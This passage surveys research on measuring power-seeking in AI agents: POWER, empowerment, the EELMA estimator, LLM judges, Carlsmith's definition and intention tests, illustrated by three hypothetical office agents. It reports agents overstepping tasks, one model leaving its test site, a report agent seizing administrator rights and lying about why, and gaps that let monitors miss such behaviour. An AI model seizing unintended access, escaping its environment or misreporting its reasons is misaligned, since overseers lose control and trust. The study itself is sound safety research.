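Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop attainable value. They criticise AUP because it requires computing the best possible behaviour for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to set λ, and guarantees nothing about how often things go wrong. In their system, several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe default action. After each action, λ goes up if something bad happened and down if nothing did. With a target of one bad outcome in ten, a bad outcome raises λ nine times as much as a good one lowers it, so the long-run rate settles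 at or below the target, provided that a high enough λ prevents harm. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave. The guarantee covers only outcomes that the designers record as bad, so an unrecorded slow gain in power wouldn't raise λ.

Another option is to penalise specific actions that a program can check for. *RLVP* (2026) reports a sixth as many destructive actions as with training on outcomes alone, while the agent issued more productive commands. This removes the need to choose auxiliary goals and baselines, but someone must write a rule in advance for each kind of harmful action, which AUP was meant to avoid.

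## Measuring control in language-model agents

Turner and colleagues could compute POWER in the two rooms because they knew every state, every move and the best policy for every goal. When a language-model agent works on a website, the state includes the page of text in front of it, its memory of earlier pages and everything on the website's server. Nobody can list all these states or find the best policy for each goal. The code Turner and colleagues used for their own examples works only in small environments where each action has a single possible outcome. Most attempts to score language-model agents have therefore used other measures. The best developed is empowerment, which does not require goals.

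### Control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the largest possible *mutual information* between an agent's actions and the state some number of steps later. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells us about another. Suppose a page has four buttons that open four different pages, and the agent is equally likely to press any of them. The page that opens reveals which button the agent pressed, and identifying one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons open the same page, it has 0 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can reliably bring about any of N states has log₂ N bits.

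The measure is lower when actions are unreliable. If each of two buttons opens its own page 90% of the time and the other button's page 10% of the time, the agent has 0.53 bits instead of 1. If every button opens a random page, the agent may see hundreds of pages but still has 0 bits.

In the two-room example, the off state has 0 bits of empowerment, which fits a deactivated agent's lack of control better than POWER's minimum of 1/2 does. An agent in the lower-right state has 1 bit at any horizon, because it can choose to be in either inner state at any later step. The lower-left state also has 1 bit at any horizon, so empowerment is the same for both states, while POWER is higher for the lower-right one.

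### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues discuss this kind of disagreement in an appendix. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, which ignores how much the agent cares about the future (its discount factor, γ). Empowerment also may never converge as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent starts in a hallway connected to four rooms and must move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits, but after an even number it is always back in the hallway, so its empowerment is 0. POWER avoids this problem because it converges to a single value as γ approaches 1.

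Their second complaint is that empowerment measures only where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent passes through one of two middle states on its way to one of two final states. In one environment the middle state determines the final state, and in the other the agent can choose the two separately. Empowerment is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.617 in the first environment and 0.667 in the second, because an agent that can choose the two separately can get the better state in each pair.

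Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring information about the agent's whole path could fix empowerment. The second environment would then have 2 bits and the first 1 bit. Over three steps, the lower-right state would have 3 bits and the lower-left state 2.32. They still prefer POWER for MDPs because it is based on optimal value.

The repair makes another problem worse. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares whole-path empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power. In one of its examples, a person wants one of four outcomes and has three steps. One assistant gives the person a board of seven switches that affect none of the outcomes. At each step the person can flip a switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. Another assistant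 lets the person go straight to any of the four outcomes, so they always get what they want, but this allows only 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore offer the board.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Empowerment and their lower bound, which rises with human power, still ranked the states differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings). Leaving goals out of a score doesn't make it neutral between them, because empowerment counts every difference between states as worth controlling. A larger Dreamland therefore always has more empowerment.

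### Estimating control from text

Researchers have used empowerment to train assistants, as in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), but Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to evaluate the agent itself. They replace the largest possible mutual information with the amount that the agent's own behaviour produces, which they call *effective empowerment*. Unlike POWER, this differs between a skilled agent and a clumsy one in the same situation. It is the average, over the agent's steps, of

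log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and the discount rate makes nearer steps more likely. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two links, each leading to a section of a website that it then never leaves. Before we know the choice, the later state has a probability of 1/2 of being in each section. Once we know it, the probability is 1 for the chosen section. The ratio is 2, so the choice gives 1 bit of information about the later state.

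In a small game, one can estimate both probabilities by counting what happened in earlier runs. Counting fails with ordinary text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, uses neural networks to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same state get similar numbers. The networks then learn to pick out a text that came later in the same run from among texts from other runs, both with and without the agent's action as an input. The estimate of the score is how much the action improves the matching.

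Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two games in which they could also compute the true values directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. The estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. As expected, an agent shut in by boxes that it couldn't move scored lowest.

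In another test, a language model reworded the descriptions. On the grid, EELMA's average estimate was 0.155 bits, close to the true 0.134, while counting gave only 0.011. In the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's average fell to 0.025 bits, though the true value was 0.295. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well the text preserves the underlying state, which is hard to check on a real website.

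Asking a language model how much control each state gives would take less compute. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and reported that its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. But their prompt asked for scores out of ten, so comparing them with values in bits isn't fair.

### Control and success on websites

Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a proxy for an agent's general ability. They adapt a proof by Myers and colleagues that high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward averaged over goals. The proof assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, that the agent can reach every state, and that it is more likely to take better actions. The first assumption has the same weakness as the uniform rewards in the two rooms, since it treats a thousand sheep states as a thousand separate places where reward could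 fall. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the link holds for realistic tasks.

The main experiment used WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, and four models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On a code-hosting site, a forum and a shop's administration pages, models with more empowerment tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship in the shop itself. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was higher than the 0.16 for the best of five simpler measures, the spread of pages visited.

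The exceptions show how an agent's control can differ from its success at tasks. Song and colleagues think the shop tasks were hard because they required reasoning about prices, not because the agents couldn't navigate the site. On the forum, Qwen failed most tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the imitation site for real websites, most often Reddit. The score was misleading about Qwen's ability, but it would matter to someone worried about agents leaving their test environment.

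A third exception came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service by calling software tools. On airline tasks, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and did better. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, the smallest model had the most empowerment. It invented many invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages that EELMA counted as influence. These messages resemble the useless switches on Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board.

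### Typing the password

EELMA can also score single actions. To test whether it identifies moments when an agent gains access, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory, it failed in all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

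Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative values are estimation errors. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 for valid and −0.112 for invalid) but not statistically significant for usernames, which GPT-4o rarely got wrong. WebArena gives no reward for logging in, and EELMA had no rule marking passwords as important. Not needing such a rule is an advantage over methods that require someone to write one for each dangerous action in advance.

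Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to screen for power-seeking, but add that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. In this test it clearly doesn't, because the tasks required the agent to log in and its instructions told it where to find the passwords. Azarm and colleagues count only what goes beyond the task, so by their standard the login would not be power-seeking. The test also compares right passwords with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many harmless clicks would score as high and be falsely flagged.

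More worryingly for monitoring, an agent that seized administrator rights at every opportunity would have a true score of 0 for doing so. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, knowing the action adds no information about what comes next. The password stood out partly because GPT-4o got it wrong in 265 of its 509 attempts. EELMA doesn't use the agent's goals as input, but its results depend on the mix of tasks that made the agent behave differently from run to run.

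Even a perfect estimate of empowerment would cover only part of what people mean by power. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, in which one good job offer is worth more than several poor ones. They also acknowledge that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over others' beliefs and decisions. An agent that persuaded an administrator to act on its behalf could gain a great deal of power without raising its own score.

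### Judges and labels

Other researchers score actions without estimating information. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's power in a state as the set of tools it can use there. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviours.

Azarm and colleagues ran 2,800 tasks with seven models on their simulated Linux computer. A language-model judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The rates, corrected for the judge's errors, ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns had a rate of 8.7%, compared with 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. These rates measure how often agents overstepped but not how much power they gained, since a needless monitoring script and a permanent key to the whole computer would each count as one case.

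Azarm and colleagues took their definition of power-seeking from the 2023 paper that introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games with labels for power and harm. Researchers still test detectors on the benchmark. In one example from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), the player can take a nap or pretend to be a rich person on a guest list, and the detector picks the second option as worse. The labels limit how well such a detector can do, and so does any tendency it has to favour an option because of the order in which the options appear.

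### What a goal average would take

No published work appears to have averaged a language-model agent's performance over goals across the states of its environment. Optimal play is unattainable, but Turner and colleagues' version of POWER for imperfect agents requires only knowing what the agent would do for each goal, and a researcher can give a language model a goal in its prompt. The researcher could put a website into a given state, give the agent many goals one at a time, and measure how often it succeeds. Testing 100 goals in each of 100 states, with ten attempts per goal, would take 100,000 runs. Successful WebArena runs averaged between 14 and 22 steps.

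The goals may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, because each goal needs a reliable check for success and somebody has to decide which goals to include. Song and colleagues added tasks written by a language model to give EELMA more data, but left those tasks out when they calculated average reward.

Song and colleagues' results allow a rough version for two states, logged in and logged out. When WebArena logged GPT-4o-mini in automatically, it completed 17 of the 182 administration tasks, or 9%. It always failed to log in by itself, and the tasks can't be completed without logging in. Averaged over these 182 goals, being logged in is worth 0.09 to GPT-4o-mini and being logged out is worth 0. The gap is smaller for GPT-4o, which could usually log in by itself. It completed 15% of the tasks when WebArena logged it in, and it would complete about 11% starting logged out if it did equally well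 after each successful login. However, all 182 goals need the administration pages, and the password would make almost no difference to the average if the goals were those of an ordinary shopper.

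## Three agents with the same score: what the measure says about intent

GPT-4o gained control over a shop's administration pages by typing a password, as instructed. An agent that had stolen the password would have gained the same control. To see what a state-based score shows about such differences, suppose an office runs three AI agents on identical computers. Each installs the same program, and the setup screen has a box that gives the agent administrator rights over the office network.

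The calendar agent books meetings. On its screen, the box for administrator rights is ticked by default, and the agent presses "Continue". The help-desk agent resets passwords, and it ticks the box because its user asked it to get those rights. The report agent sends summaries to managers. Its designers wanted useful reports but rewarded it for the number it sent, and it now aims to send as many as possible. It ticks the box because the rights will let it read every department's files and so give it more to report on.

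Suppose an ordinary account lets an agent settle in any of three lasting situations, and administrator rights let it settle in any of nine. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 without the rights and 9/10 with them, whatever the discount rate. All three agents' scores rise by 0.15, so each agent's action was POWER-seeking relative to leaving the box unticked. The counts of three and nine are arbitrary, and Thorstad's Dreamland showed how much such counts matter, but different counts would change all three scores equally.

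The formula uses the states, the moves between them, the discount rate and a distribution over goals, all of which are the same for the three agents. Adding a log of who ticked each box wouldn't change the scores as long as the goals being averaged ignored the log. Scoring each agent only by its own goal would separate the calendar agent from the other two, because it books as many meetings without the rights as with them, but we would have to know each agent's goal first.

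### Active, unintended and caused by a bad objective

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a much narrower definition. It focuses on misaligned power-seeking, which means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives.

Carlsmith's examples show what each condition excludes. A system trying to make money on the stock market might misjudge a share price. Its designers didn't intend the loss, but nothing is wrong with its objective. A system that runs an electricity grid might have a faulty objective and cut off one of two towns in certain storms. Its behaviour is misaligned and may do great harm, but it isn't seeking power. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

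Of the three office agents, only the report agent meets all the conditions. The calendar agent did not try to get the rights. The help-desk agent did, but at its user's request. The report agent ticked the box on its own initiative, against its designers' wishes, because it was pursuing the wrong thing.

The word "unintended" is needed because useful agents often have to gain some power. In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that an AI system in charge of a company can't be averse to every kind of power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. The 2021 report also says that systems with good objectives will have incentives to seek power, but that their objectives can specify which ways of seeking it are acceptable.

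Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Thorstad is also a critic of the argument, and quotes the 2025 version's definition of misaligned behaviour, which is worded the same as in 2021.

The definition is harder to apply when users and designers want different things. Suppose the office forbids agents to have administrator rights, and the help-desk agent takes them anyway because its user asked. The designers didn't intend this, but it is unclear whether an agent that does whatever its user asks has a faulty objective or only lacks information about the rules. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way to attribute behaviour to objectives and doubts the line will always be easy to draw. Carlsmith also counts power-seeking as unintended when designers think it likely and release the system anyway, but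 concedes this choice isn't particularly principled.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. If we apply the same test of motive to administrator rights, both the help-desk agent and the report agent meet it, because each ticked the box to get those rights. The test excludes only the calendar agent, and we need the word "unintended" to exclude the help-desk agent as well.

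### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

We can also ask whether the rights are of any use to an agent, given its *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers such questions with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decision and its utility.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect later clicks. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions if the opinions are a tool for getting clicks. More precisely, let d be some decision the agent could take and X the variable in question. For every optimal policy, it must be true that

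E[utility, with X as d would make it] ≠ E[utility]

where E is the expected value and only the effects that pass through X change. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Side effects that don't feed into the utility don't count, even if every optimal policy has them.

For the report agent, a path runs from the decision through the rights and the readable files to the number of reports. If it sends 40 reports a day with the rights and 10 without them, changing only the rights changes its utility, so it has an incentive to control them. The help-desk agent also has this incentive, since its utility depends on whether it does what its user asked. The calendar agent books eight meetings a day with or without the rights, so its path ends at the rights and it has no such incentive.

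Another of their concepts, the *response incentive*, distinguishes the help-desk agent from the report agent. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision when that variable changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a shutdown button should have one, so that pressing it stops the system. The user's request has a response incentive for the help-desk agent, which would leave the box unticked if the user withdrew the request. The report agent would tick the box whatever its user said.

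The diagrams can also help designers remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Similarly, the office could count only reports that the agent could have written from its own department's files.

The method has limits, several of which Everitt and colleagues state. It requires knowing the causal structure, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the rights saved the calendar agent a second per booking and it cared about speed, there would be a path from the decision through the rights to its utility, just as there is for the report agent. The diagram must also use the utility the agent actually pursues. If the report agent's diagram used its designers' goal of a few useful reports about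 one department, it would have no path through the rights and wouldn't show the problem.

### What if the agent had the rights anyway?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

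In the office, the other action is to leave the box unticked, and the IT department is guaranteed to grant the rights regardless. The table shows how much each agent gets of what it wants.

| Agent | Box ticked | Box unticked | Box unticked, rights guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar (meetings a day) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Help-desk (request fulfilled) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Report (reports a day) | 40 | 10 | 40 |

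For the help-desk and report agents, the guarantee makes leaving the box unticked as good as ticking it, so both agents intended to get the rights. For the calendar agent, leaving it unticked was already just as good without the guarantee, so that agent didn't intend to get the rights.

The full definition compares the policy the agent follows with some other policy:

E[utility of the agent's policy] ≤ E[utility of the other policy, with outcomes Y guaranteed]

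Y is a set of outcomes, held at the values the agent's own policy would produce. It must be a smallest set that makes the inequality true, which excludes side effects. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. All three outcomes belong in Y, but the newsletter the charity sends her doesn't. For the calendar agent, the inequality is already true when Y is empty, so the rights don't belong in Y.

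The definition covers instrumental goals as well as final ones. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because each of these steps helps it deliver the coffee. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. But an incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain from controlling something, while intention depends on why the agent chose its own policy.

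Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the report agent had thought the box only turned on spelling checks, it wouldn't have intended to get the rights. Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also give a *behavioural* test, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always acts optimally for its goal and departs from its default behaviour only for a strict gain.

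The last condition matters in the office example. Suppose we give the report agent a screen with the box already ticked. It leaves the tick in place whether or not we guarantee the rights, just as the calendar agent would, so the test detects no intention. The two agents act differently only if the box starts out unticked. The calendar agent then leaves it unticked, while the report agent ticks it unless we guarantee the rights.

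### Coins, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to two kinds of AI system, one of them a pair of agents that other researchers had trained on the game CoinRun. The first agent had learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so by this test getting the coin was not its intention. The second agent had trained with coins in many different places. With the coin in front of it, it no longer headed for the end, so getting the coin was its intention. Ward and colleagues point out that a complete test would have to check every possible combination of outcomes, which isn't feasible. Strictly, the first result shows only that getting the coin wasn't enough reason by itself for running to the end.

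They also tested GPT-4, now an older model. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

In another case, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped once the user said "banana". When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal that a tester can detect from behaviour alone, although here GPT-4 also wrote out its reasoning.

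The test may have failed in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test shows that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make it, because GPT-4 behaved differently once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. It may instead have recognised them from the start, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

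But a sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the agent other information. If we tell the report agent that the IT department will grant the rights anyway, it learns that somebody is paying attention to who has them, and it might leave the box unticked for that reason. The GPT-4 tests were also single conversations, and the researchers judged for themselves whether the answers had changed in meaning. The tests show how the method works but not how often it gives the right answer.

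### Green tea, whales and what makes a rise dangerous

Thorstad points out that intending to gain power doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous, because POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals in general. Turner and colleagues' results are just as compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. If the report agent intended to read every department's files so that it could warn staff about security holes, its score would still rise by 0.15.

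The well-meaning version isn't automatically safe either. If its designers had wanted it to stay out of payroll records, its access would be unintended however helpful it was. Heitzig and Potham's robot, which sometimes disables its own off switch to preserve human power, shows that an agent can resist control for benevolent reasons.

Thorstad used the bank robbery to illustrate that an agent won't necessarily pursue what would help it. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents will pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. A score for states bears most directly on what would help an agent.

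Before we call a rise in the score dangerous, we need to know what the agent can now do to others. Two agents could both go from three options to nine, one by gaining six fonts and the other by gaining the power to delete staff accounts. We also need to know whether people can take the power back, and whether the agent would use it against them.

Carlsmith's later essay breaks the last question into parts. An agent compares its best way of "going rogue" (seeking power in problematic and unintended ways) with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how good the alternative is, how much the agent wants the power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get the power. In Carlsmith's example, an employee could steal $10 million from her company but would have to lie, live on the run and accept a 50% chance of failure.

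Suppose the report agent would send 10 reports a day without taking the rights, 40 if it took them and got away with it, and none if the staff noticed and switched it off. If it cares only about the number of reports, it takes the rights whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 25%. If it also dislikes breaking rules as much as losing five reports a day, it takes them only if it thinks the chance is above 37.5%. The rise in POWER from holding the rights is the same in both cases.

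Moral motivation could be one source of that dislike. Thorstad objects that many power-seeking theorems are about agents without much moral motivation, and thinks anyone who expects AI systems to lack it has to argue for that expectation.

Carlsmith argues that these details matter less as an agent becomes more powerful. If the report agent were certain to succeed, its dislike of breaking rules would have to be worth at least 30 reports a day to stop it. If it had many ways of getting the rights, it could probably find one that broke no rule it cared about. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover rely on this kind of easy success, and that the case is much less clear without it.

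### Reasons to ignore motive

Working out an agent's motives takes information that people often don't have, but scoring states doesn't require knowing the agent's motives. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a real system's causal beliefs are hard to examine. Carlsmith's 2021 report suggests that if attributing behaviour to objectives proves too hard, we could stop talking about alignment and focus on unintended behaviour, or on catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source".

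An agent also can't change its score by giving a false reason for its actions. The report agent could write that its user had asked for the administrator rights, and anyone who relied on that explanation would mistake it for the help-desk agent. The rights would still raise its score by 0.15. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by announcing its plans.

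The strongest reason to measure power without regard to intent is that a risky position stays risky even if the agent reached it innocently. The calendar agent doesn't want its access rights, but an attacker who tricked it with a false meeting invitation could use them, and a software update could give it a new aim. Carlsmith's later essay describes this kind of exposure as vulnerability to an AI system's motivations, in which people know that the system has a dangerous option and count on it not wanting to take it. Carlsmith recommends both shaping what AI systems want and limiting what they can do. Removing the calendar agent's access rights would be an easy precaution, since nobody needs it to have them.

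Looking only for intended effects can also miss real harm. Suppose the report agent's changes to the network lock out the human administrator, and the lockout doesn't help with its reports. Ward and colleagues' definition wouldn't count the lockout as intended, because it covers only *direct* intent and leaves out the near-certain side effects that the law sometimes treats as *indirect* intent. A separate POWER score for the administrator would still fall.

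Nobody can compute POWER for a real office network or for a language-model agent on a website. But a security team can list the agents that have administrator rights, and this list has the same advantages as POWER because it doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. It would also flag the help-desk agent, which needs its rights, so somebody would have to check that case by hand.

Motive matters again once the office acts on the list. Suppose it takes the rights away from all three agents. The calendar agent still books eight meetings a day. The help-desk agent tells its user that it can no longer do the task. The report agent now sends 30 fewer reports a day, so it has a reason to look for another way in, perhaps by asking the help-desk agent for a password. Carlsmith contrasts systems like the report agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.
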